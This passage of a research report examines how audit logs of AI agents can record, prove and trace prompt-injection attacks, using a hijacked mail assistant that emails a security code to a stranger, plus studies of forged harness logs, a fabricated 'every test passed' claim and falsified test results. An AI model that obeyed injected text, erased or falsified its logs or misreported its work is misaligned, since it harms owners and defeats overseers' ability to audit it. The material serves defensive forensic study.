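A log of prompts and answers may be enough for a chatbot but not for an agent, because it leaves out the agent's actions. In the mailbox example, the log would contain the request for a summary and a good summary, but not the email that sent the security code to the stranger.

A proposed internet standard requires more, but still omits a crucial detail. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how agents should prove their identity and obtain permissions. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, has since adopted the draft, now known as AIMS. The version the IETF (2026) published in July lists seven items that every audit log must record. The table applies them to the earlier research-notes example, in which the agent sends one report to the supervisor and another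 to the attacker.

| Required by AIMS | Report to the supervisor | Report to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Mail agent | Mail agent |
| Person it acts for | Owner | Owner |
| Tool or resource | Email | Email |
| Action and decision | Send; allowed | Send; allowed |
| Time and task number | 10:02:14, task 119 | 10:02:31, task 119 |
| Risk state behind the decision | Normal | Normal |
| Access withdrawn, and why | None | None |

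The two entries are identical except for the time. Zhao points out that the AIMS minimum covers the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. So an agent can meet the minimum without recording the one fact that distinguishes the theft from the requested email.

Two of the items AIMS lists could be useful in a home log. The risk state could hold a score like PRISM's, and the item on withdrawn access could show when an alarm put the agent into read-only mode. The list is a minimum, so a developer can add the tool-call arguments. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a companion record with a cryptographic commitment to the exact request the agent sent. An investigator could use the commitment to verify a copy of the request, but would still need that copy to read the recipient's address. Both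 documents are drafts, and neither creates a legal duty.

### A storage budget

In Xu and colleagues' study, agents with CapLite used an average of 17,100 tokens per task. A full transcript of that length would take up about 68 KB at 4 bytes per token, a reasonable assumption for English text. The budget below assumes 200 tasks a day, which is a heavy load for a small device. At the Raspberry Pi's reading speed, the model would need about six hours a day just to read that much text.

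Structured records take much less space. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a record with all eight fields and protection against tampering took 512 bytes, while a plain log entry took 272. Stone (2026) proposes a smaller record of about 200 bytes for frequent monitoring. The table assumes ten records per task.

| What the log keeps | Per task | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, undefended agent (28,000 tokens) | 112 KB | 22 MB | 8.2 GB |
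| Full transcript, agent with CapLite (17,100 tokens) | 68 KB | 14 MB | 5.0 GB |
| Ten records of 512 bytes | 5 KB | 1 MB | 0.37 GB |
| Ten plain entries of 272 bytes | 3 KB | 0.5 MB | 0.20 GB |
| Ten records of 200 bytes | 2 KB | 0.4 MB | 0.15 GB |

The transcript figures are upper bounds, because they count the same text again in every model call. Suppose the context starts with *s* tokens and grows by *g* tokens between calls. Over *n* calls, the total is:

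tokens processed = *n* × *s* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

distinct tokens = *s* + *g* × (*n* − 1)

If the context starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 500 with each call, the model processes 15,000 tokens over five calls, but only 4,000 are distinct. If the first 2,000 are the system prompt and tool descriptions, the harness can store them once for all tasks. The other 2,000 take up 8 KB per task, or about 0.6 GB a year. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that by storing each piece of text once, a harness could keep everything the agent reads in little more space than the structured records need.

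The budget covers text only. One 5 MB attachment takes as much space as five days of 512-byte records, so for large files the harness might keep only each file's name, size and fingerprint.

Writing each record took a median of about 0.05 milliseconds on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. A Raspberry Pi would be slower, but the delay would still be tiny compared with the seconds that each model call takes.

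### What a fingerprint cannot recover

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value computed from a text that changes if even one character of the text changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use 32-byte fingerprints, which take far less space than a 500-word email of about 2,600 bytes. If the owner still has the parcel notice, the harness can recompute its fingerprint and confirm that the agent read exactly that text.

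If the owner has deleted the email, or the attacker has changed the web page, the fingerprint shows only that the agent read something, because nobody can recover the hostile sentence from it. Investigators also can't run newer detectors on a log of fingerprints, because it doesn't contain the original text.

Fingerprints don't always protect privacy either. A six-digit security code has only a million possible values, so anyone who obtains its fingerprint can quickly find the code by trying them all. Mixing a secret value into the calculation prevents this, as long as the secret stays out of the log.

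### Keeping the right text long enough

Tool calls that send data or change something, including requests to web addresses, are the most important to store in full because their arguments show what an attacker achieved. These calls are usually short, and even a 500-word email body adds only a few kilobytes.

However, their arguments don't show how the attack began, because the hostile text normally arrives in the result of an earlier read-only call. The harness can preserve that text in a rolling buffer, which keeps every tool result in full for a fixed period and then replaces it with a fingerprint. It keeps the full text longer if a detector flagged it, if code refused a later call in the same task, or if the agent wrote to a new recipient. At 14 MB a day, a 30-day buffer needs at most about 410 MB.

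The buffer has to cover whole conversations, not just the last few calls, because an agent may follow an injection many steps after reading it. Thirty days may also be too short for an owner who discovers a false payment on a monthly bank statement.

If the harness deletes the oldest text when the buffer is full, an attacker could push evidence out by sending the agent many long emails. Reserving separate space for write calls and flagged text would protect the most important entries, and the harness could warn the owner when the rest of the buffer fills unusually fast.

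A device that is often offline can save its records and upload them when it reconnects. At 1 MB a day, the structured records are small enough for almost any connection. Until the upload, the only copy is on a device that the attacker may have reached, so the harness should upload records of write calls first.

### A second copy of the mailbox

A log that keeps full tool results is partly a copy of the owner's mailbox. It can contain messages the owner has since deleted and private information from people who never agreed to use the agent. It can also contain passwords and access tokens, which are credentials that let software into an account. The IETF draft recommends logging an identifier or fingerprint of each access token instead of the token itself.

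The harness should also keep the log outside the folders that the agent can read. Otherwise an attacker could use an injection to make the agent search the log, which may be easier than searching the mailbox because the agent has already collected the interesting emails there.

Encryption can limit how much an investigator sees. In Agent Flight Recorder, every entry has its own key, which the software derives in two steps:

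batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

entry key = HKDF(batch key, entry number)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. The same inputs always give the same key, but nobody can work out the batch key from an entry key. An owner could therefore give an investigator the keys to three entries out of a thousand without revealing the other 997.

This arrangement makes it harder to erase a single entry, because anyone with the batch key can derive the entry's key again after it is deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch key. With 100 entries per batch, as in most of their tests, and ten entries per task, erasing one email would affect about ten tasks. By the same reasoning, anyone with the master secret can recreate the batch key, so the entry isn't erased while the device keeps the master secret.

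A small device could avoid this problem by encrypting each entry with its own random key and storing the keys separately. At 2,000 entries a day, 32-byte keys would take up 23 MB a year. Deleting a key would make every copy of its entry unreadable, including copies already uploaded, as long as no copy of the key survives. That is hard to guarantee on a microSD card because flash memory can retain deleted data for a while.

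aiAuthZ, the gateway described earlier, takes a simpler approach. It encrypts all contents with a single master key. When an entry passes its retention period, the gateway deletes the encrypted contents but keeps the decision and the fingerprint, and it logs the deletion. The hash chain, which links the entries so that later edits show, remains intact. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", although it removes the data and not the key. An old backup would therefore still be readable to anyone with the master key.

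Even after erasure, the remaining record can show whom the owner dealt with and when. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying keys may not satisfy the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because compliance depends partly on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details still identify someone. The owner also has to weigh erasure against the need to keep evidence, so it would be sensible to suspend automatic deletion as soon as an attack is suspected.

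### When the law requires a log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, and Annex I covers products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

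The duty depends on what a system does rather than the size of its model. An assistant that summarises its owner's mail would normally fall outside both annexes, but the same small model could fall under Annex III if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would show whether a claim such as "a person approves every external email" is true. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A developer could therefore record events automatically and still lack the evidence to explain an injection.

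### What Windows records

An operating system can log an agent's actions independently of the harness. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes a Windows registry of agent connectors, which are MCP servers that give agents access to apps and files. Calls to registered connectors pass through a proxy that checks who is calling, enforces permissions and logs every interaction. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, both users and administrators can log and audit this traffic.

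Windows can also separate an agent's actions from its owner's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes separate accounts for agents, and Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says administrators will be able to observe these accounts with familiar event-log tools. For agents that run in the user's session, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* mentions tags that attribute processes to an agent. These features would help an investigator tell whether the owner or the agent deleted a file, but not which email led the agent to do it.

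These provisions have gaps. As of December 2025, the separate accounts were part of a preview that was off by default and only an administrator could turn on. Microsoft's security principles describe the tamper-evident log as a goal rather than a finished feature, saying that Windows "should be able to verify" agents' actions with one. The page on the experimental features doesn't list the log's fields or say how long Windows keeps it, so an owner can't assume that it records who an email was sent to.

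The proxy also covers only registered connectors. Origin, a security company, notes that developers don't have to register their MCP servers, and lists event logging as a benefit of registration. An agent that uses an unregistered server, or a tool built into its own harness, could act without leaving an entry in the proxy's log. An owner can test this by asking the agent to send a harmless email and then looking for the recipient in the Windows log. The same test is also useful on a phone, a Mac or a Raspberry Pi, where the harness may be the only program that recorded the email.

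## Can the record be trusted after an attack?

Trust in a log depends on two separate properties, integrity and completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it, and it is complete if the harness recorded everything that happened. Cryptography can protect integrity with little computation, even on a small device, but it can't establish completeness, because no calculation on a log can reveal an entry that was never in it. Checking completeness requires a component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run.

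### How far the attacker got

A prompt injection lets an attacker control what the model writes, but it doesn't by itself give them control of the harness. In the mailbox example, the harness's code would still work normally, so it would log the email to the stranger as accurately as any other.

The log is less safe if the agent's tools can reach it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple JSON log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. An agent that can run shell commands could follow an injected instruction to delete the last few lines of the log. Operating systems offer defences such as strict file permissions and, on Linux, an append-only setting that lets programs add lines but not change old ones. An administrator can switch that setting off, so it protects the log only if the agent runs without administrator rights.

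In the worst case the attacker controls the harness or the whole device, and can then change old entries and write false new ones.

### A hash chain by hand

In a hash chain, each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. Real systems compute the fingerprint with a function such as SHA-256, which makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The example below uses a much weaker function that a reader can check by hand. It multiplies the stored fingerprint by 7, adds the number of letters in the entry, and keeps the last two digits.

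| Entry | Text | Letters | Stored fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read mail | 8 | 00 | 08 |
| 2 | search code | 10 | 08 | 66 |
| 3 | send code to stranger | 18 | 66 | 80 |

The fingerprint of entry 2, for example, is 7 × 8 + 10 = 66. No entry stores the last fingerprint, 80, because nothing follows entry 3. Suppose the owner's phone received a copy of this last fingerprint when the harness wrote entry 3. The next table shows what happens if an attacker later changes the log.

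| Change | Check of the log alone | Check against the phone's copy (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 to "search notes" | Fails: entry 2 now gives 67, but entry 3 stores 66 | Not needed |
| Delete entry 2 | Fails: entry 1 gives 08, but entry 3 stores 66 | Not needed |
| Cut off entry 3 | Passes | Fails: the log ends at 66 |
| Edit entry 3 to "send code to owner" | Passes | Fails: the log ends at 77 |
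| Rewrite entries 2 and 3 as "search notes" and "write summary", and recalculate | Passes | Fails: the log ends at 81 |

The full rewrite works because the function is public, so anyone can recalculate the chain. Signing each entry with a secret key would stop an attacker who has only the log file, but not one who controls the harness, because the harness needs the key to sign new entries.

Now suppose the harness never logs the email to the stranger and writes "write summary" as entry 3 from the start. The fingerprint is 74, so the phone receives 74. Every later check passes because the log has integrity, even though it is incomplete.

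### Merkle trees and anchoring

Anchoring means storing the latest fingerprint with an outside party, as the phone did here. Without it, a log on a separate machine can be completely rewritten in the same way. Kodathala acknowledges that only an external anchor would reveal that someone with enough access had rewritten aiAuthZ's entire audit database.

A Merkle tree lets one anchor cover many entries. The software joins the fingerprints of a batch in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left. For a batch of 100 entries, the owner can prove that the root covers a particular entry by supplying that entry and seven fingerprints, which total 224 bytes, and can keep the other 99 entries private.

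Bindschaedler and colleagues also link each batch to the one before it:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, H is the fingerprint function and ‖ joins two values. The device anchors only *R*ₜ, which is 32 bytes. If an attacker deletes a whole batch, the next anchored value no longer matches the remaining batches.

Several kinds of outside party can hold the anchor. A timestamping authority signs the fingerprint together with the time. A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't alter unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, because two organisations in a dispute might not have agreed in advance on whom to trust. An owner checking their own device has no opposing party to convince, so a timestamping authority or a second device would usually be enough.

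Cost isn't a serious obstacle either. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee blockchain built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the 2,000 entries a day assumed in the storage budget, using the low-fee chain would cost about $17 a year, with an anchor every 72 minutes on average.

The tests covered four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic entries. In a fork, the attacker creates a second history that shares its beginning with the real one.

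| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed edits and deletions of the final entry, one position in ten, for the same reason as in the three-entry example. The Merkle tree caught those too, because the verifier still had the fingerprints from when the batch closed. An attacker who controls the device could replace those fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore warn that, after a takeover, detecting entries cut from the end of the log requires copies kept elsewhere.

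The full system took 48 microseconds to write an entry. The chain accounts for most of that time, since structured entries without one took only 6 microseconds. Closing a batch of 100 entries took about 4 milliseconds, or 30 milliseconds when the software also had to sign an anchor.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey pointed out in 1999 that once an attacker fully controls a machine, nothing can guarantee that new log entries are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit. Anchoring protects only the entries anchored before the takeover, so anchoring more often leaves fewer recent entries that an attacker could rewrite. Their paper also states that completeness isn't one of the system's goals, and if an action bypasses the recorder, the log contains no sign of it.

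### False logs with valid chains

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, mostly for programming, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log.

Language models did this audit and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found that no framework passed. People checked a sample of the audit's other verdicts but none of these 16, so the result depends on the two models having read the code correctly.

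The researchers then made aider, a programming agent, write false logs with a hash chain over them. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

A log can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it rejected replies without logging them, either for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument. Nothing in the logs showed that these replies were missing.

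The rejected calls never ran, so these gaps didn't hide any completed actions, but similar gaps could hide an attempted attack. The researchers found that 33 of the 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### Why a log can't prove itself complete

Zhao gives a formal argument for why better seals wouldn't solve this. Suppose the owner wants to verify that the agent sent no email without approval, and consider two possible histories:

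- The agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both approved, and logged both.
- The agent also sent email *c*, which nobody approved, and the harness left it out of the log.

The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both. "True" would be wrong for the second history and "false" would be wrong for the first, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable".

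Signatures, chains and anchors don't change this, because the software calculates them from the log entries, which are the same in both histories. Zhao proves that if a violation could always have gone unrecorded, no sound rule can confirm the claim. But one unapproved email in an independent record is enough to disprove it, provided the list of approvals is complete.

In Zhao's model, the agent's operator may omit actions from the record but never invents them. Aider's false paragraphs show that a harness can do both, so the real problem is somewhat harder than the one Zhao models.

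In an invented example, Zhao describes a signed log that lists three emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing mail, recorded four. The log's signatures and chain are valid, so the mismatch shows up only when the log is compared with the gateway's record. But the fourth email could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account. This is a good reason to give a home assistant its own login, if the mail service allows it, so that the service can record whether the assistant or a person sent a message.

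### Could a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether people and language models can spot a false log. They used 115 pairs of logs, each with an original and a copy in which one entry had been removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of 20 people judged the logs one at a time. Three panel members saw each log, and the majority decided the panel's verdict.

| Reader | Altered logs identified | Originals wrongly called altered |
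|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most altered logs, but largely because it tended to label any log as altered. The researchers had refined the changes until another model could no longer reliably distinguish the altered copy from the original when given both, so clumsier tampering would be easier to detect.

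Omissions were especially hard to spot. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference too small to be useful. It rejected all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

The models were much better at diagnosing the software fault, which they named from the logs in 74% to 91% of runs. An investigator could therefore get a correct and convincing explanation of the fault from a model that cannot tell whether the log is genuine. The models also overestimated the share of their citations that were supported by more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

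### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues had other software record the same runs. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and a separate monitor logged every program that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger that the harness couldn't edit. The ledger used a hash chain and took its timestamps from a public service.

Code then compared the ledger with the harness's log. An entry found only in the ledger was an omission, and one found only in the log was an invention or a changed entry. If a mail assistant's harness left the call that emailed the stranger out of its log, the ledger would still contain the model's reply proposing that call.

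The fairest test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses, with all the comparison rules fixed in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 changed entries and 29 of 30 omissions. In the 84 original logs, it reported no invented or changed entries. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but these were real, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these false alarms occurred for a harmless reason, which is that the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model and so never passes through the proxy. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, the comparison flagged only one original. An owner should therefore expect to adjust the rules on ordinary logs before relying on the alarms. The software has about 230 lines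 of code, plus 15 to 26 for each log format.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to invent entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry account for only one log entry, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 logs from one harness that had no forged entries.

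A harness can also give the model false results. In another experiment, it changed a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The proxy sees only the model's traffic, so it recorded the false result too, and the two records agreed. The monitor had independently recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the tests had failed.

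These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and none involved a prompt injection. The researchers also blocked every network route out of the sandbox except the proxy. A home agent needs to reach mail servers and websites, so its owner would have to monitor more routes.

### Who can keep the second record on one device?

Four candidates could keep a second record for a small agent. The table applies each to a hijacked mail assistant.

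| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | The hostile email and the tool call the model proposed | Whether the call ran | A takeover of the device, or a harness that acts without the model |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The recipient, if the connection is encrypted | An attacker with administrator rights |
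| Protected compartment | Whatever passes through it | Any call that takes another route | Flaws in the hardware or in the compartment's own software |
| Remote service | The email it was asked to send | What the agent had read | A service that doesn't cooperate |

The inference engine, the program that runs the model, receives the same text as the proxy in Dai and colleagues' tests, including tool results that the harness passes back to the model. It counts as a second writer only if it runs as a separate process, under a user account that the harness can't control. Many small agents load the model inside the harness, so one program writes both records.

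When the model runs on the owner's device, there is also no outside check on the ledger, because no model provider holds copies of the calls. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each was identical to the ledger's copy. This comparison would reveal an operator who had rewritten the ledger.

The operating system records actions that never pass through the model. Combining its record with the inference engine's would show both the call the model proposed and some of what the device then did.

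A protected compartment could keep recording even if the operating system were compromised. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) places the agent, the model and outside applications in separate virtual machines on one device. The hardware prevents the main operating system from reading or changing their memory. Each virtual machine can also provide attestation, a signed statement of which software it started with.

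Abdollahi and colleagues measured the added running time using two agents and two small models. Running the agent and the model in separate compartments took at most 5.15% longer than running them as ordinary processes. With Llama 3.2 1B, a typical chatbot query took 290 seconds instead of 278. Both times are long because the test used a prototype board, as no device with the necessary Arm technology was on sale. The researchers expect modern phones to be much faster.

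AgenTEE isolates software and doesn't include a log. A developer could put a recorder in another compartment, but the measurements don't cover that. Attestation shows only that the right software started, and a model inside a compartment can still follow an injection. The main operating system decides when each compartment runs, so it could stop the recorder. An investigator would notice the missing entries only if another record covered the same period.

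The remote service that carries out an action is in the best position when the whole device is under suspicion. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that services issue receipts:

1. The agent presents its access token, and the service performs or refuses the action.
2. The service writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and signs it.
3. The service lodges the receipt in a transparency log.
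4. The owner later searches that log for the token's fingerprint and checks each receipt's signature.

An attacker who controls the device can't remove these receipts, but the scheme works only with services that adopt it. A website run by the attacker has no reason to issue a receipt for the private data it receives.

Many services already keep a simpler record. A bank statement shows a payment whether or not the harness logged it, and a sent folder shows an email. But an agent with permission to delete mail could empty the sent folder, so the owner should withhold that permission or use the provider's activity log if there is one. For a mail assistant on today's hardware, the most practical option is probably to combine a separate inference engine's log of what the model read and proposed with the mail provider's record of sent mail.

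### Anchoring after a spell offline

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an agent that can't reach its anchoring service keeps running without anchors, and the period whose records an attacker could rewrite grows until the connection returns.

Suppose a device anchors its log at 8:00 and then loses its connection. At 11:00 the agent reads a hostile email that was already in the synchronised mailbox, and deletes some of the owner's files. By noon the attacker's code has taken over the harness and rewritten the entries made since 8:00. The device reconnects at 18:00 and anchors the false log. That anchor is valid, but it proves only that the log existed in this form by 18:00. Entries from before 8:00 are still protected, but later ones are only as reliable as the device.

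A second device on the home network, such as a phone or router, can narrow this gap by storing the latest fingerprint every few minutes, as long as the agent can't change the stored copies. This doesn't require an internet connection.

An offline agent can't send email or pay anyone over the internet, so the harness can also queue these calls and, when the connection returns, anchor the log before releasing them. An attacker who takes over the device after that can't erase the queued calls from the log unnoticed. Actions on the device itself, such as deleting files or unlocking a door, don't need a connection, so they benefit more from the nearby device.

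Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protects older entries even while the device is offline. The device authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces that key with its fingerprint and erases the original. An attacker who takes over the device at noon gets only the current key and can't work backwards to the one needed to forge the 11:00 entry. The owner can check the entries later with a copy of the first key, kept off the device. The attacker could still delete the most recent entries, so the device should also anchor its log as soon as it reconnects.

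An attacker who controls the device might also block anchoring and make it look like a network fault. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having an outside party watch for late anchors. For a home device, the owner's phone could do this by raising an alert when the agent is clearly online but no new fingerprint has arrived.

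## Can investigators trace an attack back to its source?

Investigators can often find the tool result that carried an injection into an agent, and the calls that followed from it, if the log kept the full text. In the most complete test so far, *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) located the right log line for 94% of successful attacks. Identifying the person responsible is much harder, because an agent's log usually contains at most an address or an account name for whoever wrote the hostile text.

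### What an investigation looks for

An investigation usually begins with one suspicious action, such as the unexplained item in the sent folder. Investigators then have four tasks, which the table illustrates with the earlier mailbox example.

| Task | Answer in the example | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the injection point | The call that fetched the day's mail | Shows where the harness needs a stronger check |
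| Identify the source document | The parcel notice | The owner can delete it before the agent reads it again |
| List the attacker's actions | The search for the security code and the email that sent it | The owner can change the code and look for further damage |
| Name the attacker | Unknown | The owner or the police could act against a person |

An investigator can't identify the source from the injection point alone, because one call returned four messages. The attack may also have started in an earlier session. If the agent saved the hostile text in its memory and acted on it a week later, the injection point in the later session is only the call that read the memory. The investigator then has to find the earlier call that saved the text, but that call may be older than the log.

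The mailbox agent's log contains the address that sent the parcel notice and the address that received the code. The attacker may have forged the first or taken over someone else's account. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the FBI identified the people behind the 2020 Twitter scam, in which criminals used prominent accounts to ask for Bitcoin. The FBI compared Discord chat logs, leaked databases from hacker forums, cryptocurrency transactions and IP addresses. Identifying the sender of the parcel notice would take the same kinds of outside records, although the Twitter scam wasn't a prompt injection. Mail providers, websites and banks hold most of these, and an ordinary owner can't make them hand the records over.

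Developers may instead need to find the line of source code where the injection entered. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant that wrote a false report after reading a poisoned file. Its log listed the research plan and the web pages it visited, but no function calls. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have let the file in, and investigators could use the log to rule out only 377 of them. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would take hours.

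Cai and colleagues' tool groups code by the kind of information it handles, so an analyst can ask, for example, only for calls that read stored documents. In each of eight incidents, it narrowed the search to the one correct call. However, it covers only programs in which code fixes the order of the steps, so it excludes the agents discussed here, whose model chooses the next step as it runs.

### Following a value back through the log

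The simplest tracing method looks for data that two calls share. Code takes a value from the suspicious action, such as the recipient's address, and searches everything the agent read earlier. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, define the result as a set:

*H*(*s*, *a*) = { *e* : *e* came before action *a*, and *s* occurs in *e* }

Here *s* is the value, *a* is the action and *e* is any earlier record from outside. In the mailbox example, *s* is the stranger's address and *a* is the call that sent the code. Only the parcel notice contains that address, so the set has one member. The search needs no language model, and even a Raspberry Pi could run it over a day's log.

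The method finds possible sources but does not prove which one the attack came from. Several records may contain the same address, or the model may have put the address together from pieces. Some harmful calls have no arguments, so there is nothing to search for. Gaps in the log are also a common problem. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigations using ordinary system logs, lists missing data and an unmanageable number of links between events among the main causes of failure.

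Separate fields make such searches more precise, as the earlier search for a policy check showed. In another query, Bindschaedler and colleagues asked whether a different agent had delegated the harmful action. A keyword search returned all 13 entries about delegation, but only one was relevant. A structured query followed a stored link and returned only that one. The plain log had no links between entries, so searching it couldn't reconstruct the sequence from the poisoned document to the harmful call.

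The keyword searches used broad terms, which favoured the structured log. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that the results partly reflect the search tool. In the mailbox example, no stored link could show which of the four emails the model was following, because the harness doesn't have that information.

### Scoring the text

Attribution methods try to answer that question by giving each piece of text a score for its contribution to the model's output. One of them measures how much less likely the output becomes when a piece is missing:

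score(*i*) = P(output | whole context) − P(output | context without piece *i*)

Suppose the model gives the harmful email a probability of 0.60 with all four messages present, 0.59 without a newsletter and 0.01 without the parcel notice. Each message's score is the drop in probability when it is removed, so the newsletter scores 0.01 and the parcel notice 0.59. This calculation requires the model's own probabilities, which online services often withhold but the owner of a local model can read directly.

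*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and two others on Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The overlap between the attribution methods' highest-scoring pieces and the real injection was only 0.21 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. It was hard to choose a score above which a piece should count as hostile, and the scores were less informative when an injection disrupted the user's task but the model did not carry out the attacker's.

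PromptLocate itself reached 0.94 to 0.98 on the same attacks. Yao and colleagues class it as an attribution method, but it doesn't measure what drove the model's action. It looks for text that reads like an injection:

1. **Split the text.** Code starts a new piece wherever two neighbouring words have little to do with each other in meaning.
2. **Find the instructions.** A detector with 7 billion parameters reads from the beginning of the text up to some piece and judges whether that stretch contains an injection. By halving the range each time, it finds the piece at which the answer changes. With 16 pieces this takes four checks. The program removes that piece and repeats the search until the rest looks clean.
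3. **Find the attacker's data.** An injection may also include material for the model to work on. GPT-2, a very small language model, tests whether a piece following an instruction fits the text around it.

The test in the last step compares two probabilities:

inconsistency = log P(later text | earlier text) − log P(later text | earlier text and the piece)

A positive result means that the piece makes the later text less likely, so it probably came from someone else.

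Reading longer stretches matters because short pieces give a detector little evidence. When the detector judged pieces one at a time, it missed 63% of the hostile ones. On AgentDojo, PromptLocate recovered between 73% (in the Slack suite) and 96% (in Banking) of the injected words. Removing the text it found reduced attack success from 92% to 5% in Slack and from 65% to zero in Banking. Under eight adaptive attacks, the overlap score fell no lower than 0.86. Each search took about 11 seconds on a workstation GPU, which is slow for a filter but fast enough for an investigation. The owner can run the search on a borrowed computer.

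PromptLocate can also help investigators trace an injection to the accounts that posted it. Jia and colleagues split an injection across three of a product's ten reviews. PromptLocate missed 2% to 4% of the hostile reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the others. The shop could then look up which accounts had posted the flagged reviews, although an account alone doesn't identify the person who used it.

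An investigator has to know which tool result is contaminated before using PromptLocate. If two emails contain injections, the program can find both, but it can't identify which one the agent obeyed. It would also probably miss a forged account number in an invoice, because a false fact contains no instruction to detect.

### Removing the text and running the task again

An investigator can test whether suspect text caused a harmful action by deleting the text and running the task again to see whether the action recurs. This test can make harmless text look like the cause. Deleting the user's request, for example, would also have prevented the theft, because the agent would never have opened the mailbox. The test can also miss a hostile instruction that appears in two emails, because deleting only one of them might change nothing.

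A model may also respond differently to the same text by chance, which makes an attack harder to trace. Yun and colleagues tried the method on hosted models and had only one suitable incident. The harmful action didn't recur in two reruns without the suspect text or in two unchanged reruns, so they couldn't tell whether the text had caused it.

If an unchanged run repeats the action with probability *p*, the chance that *n* reruns all fail to repeat it is:

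(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To bring this chance below 5%, an investigator needs two reruns if *p* is 0.9, nine if it is 0.3 and 59 if it is 0.05. The investigator therefore has to rerun the unchanged task first, enough times to estimate *p*.

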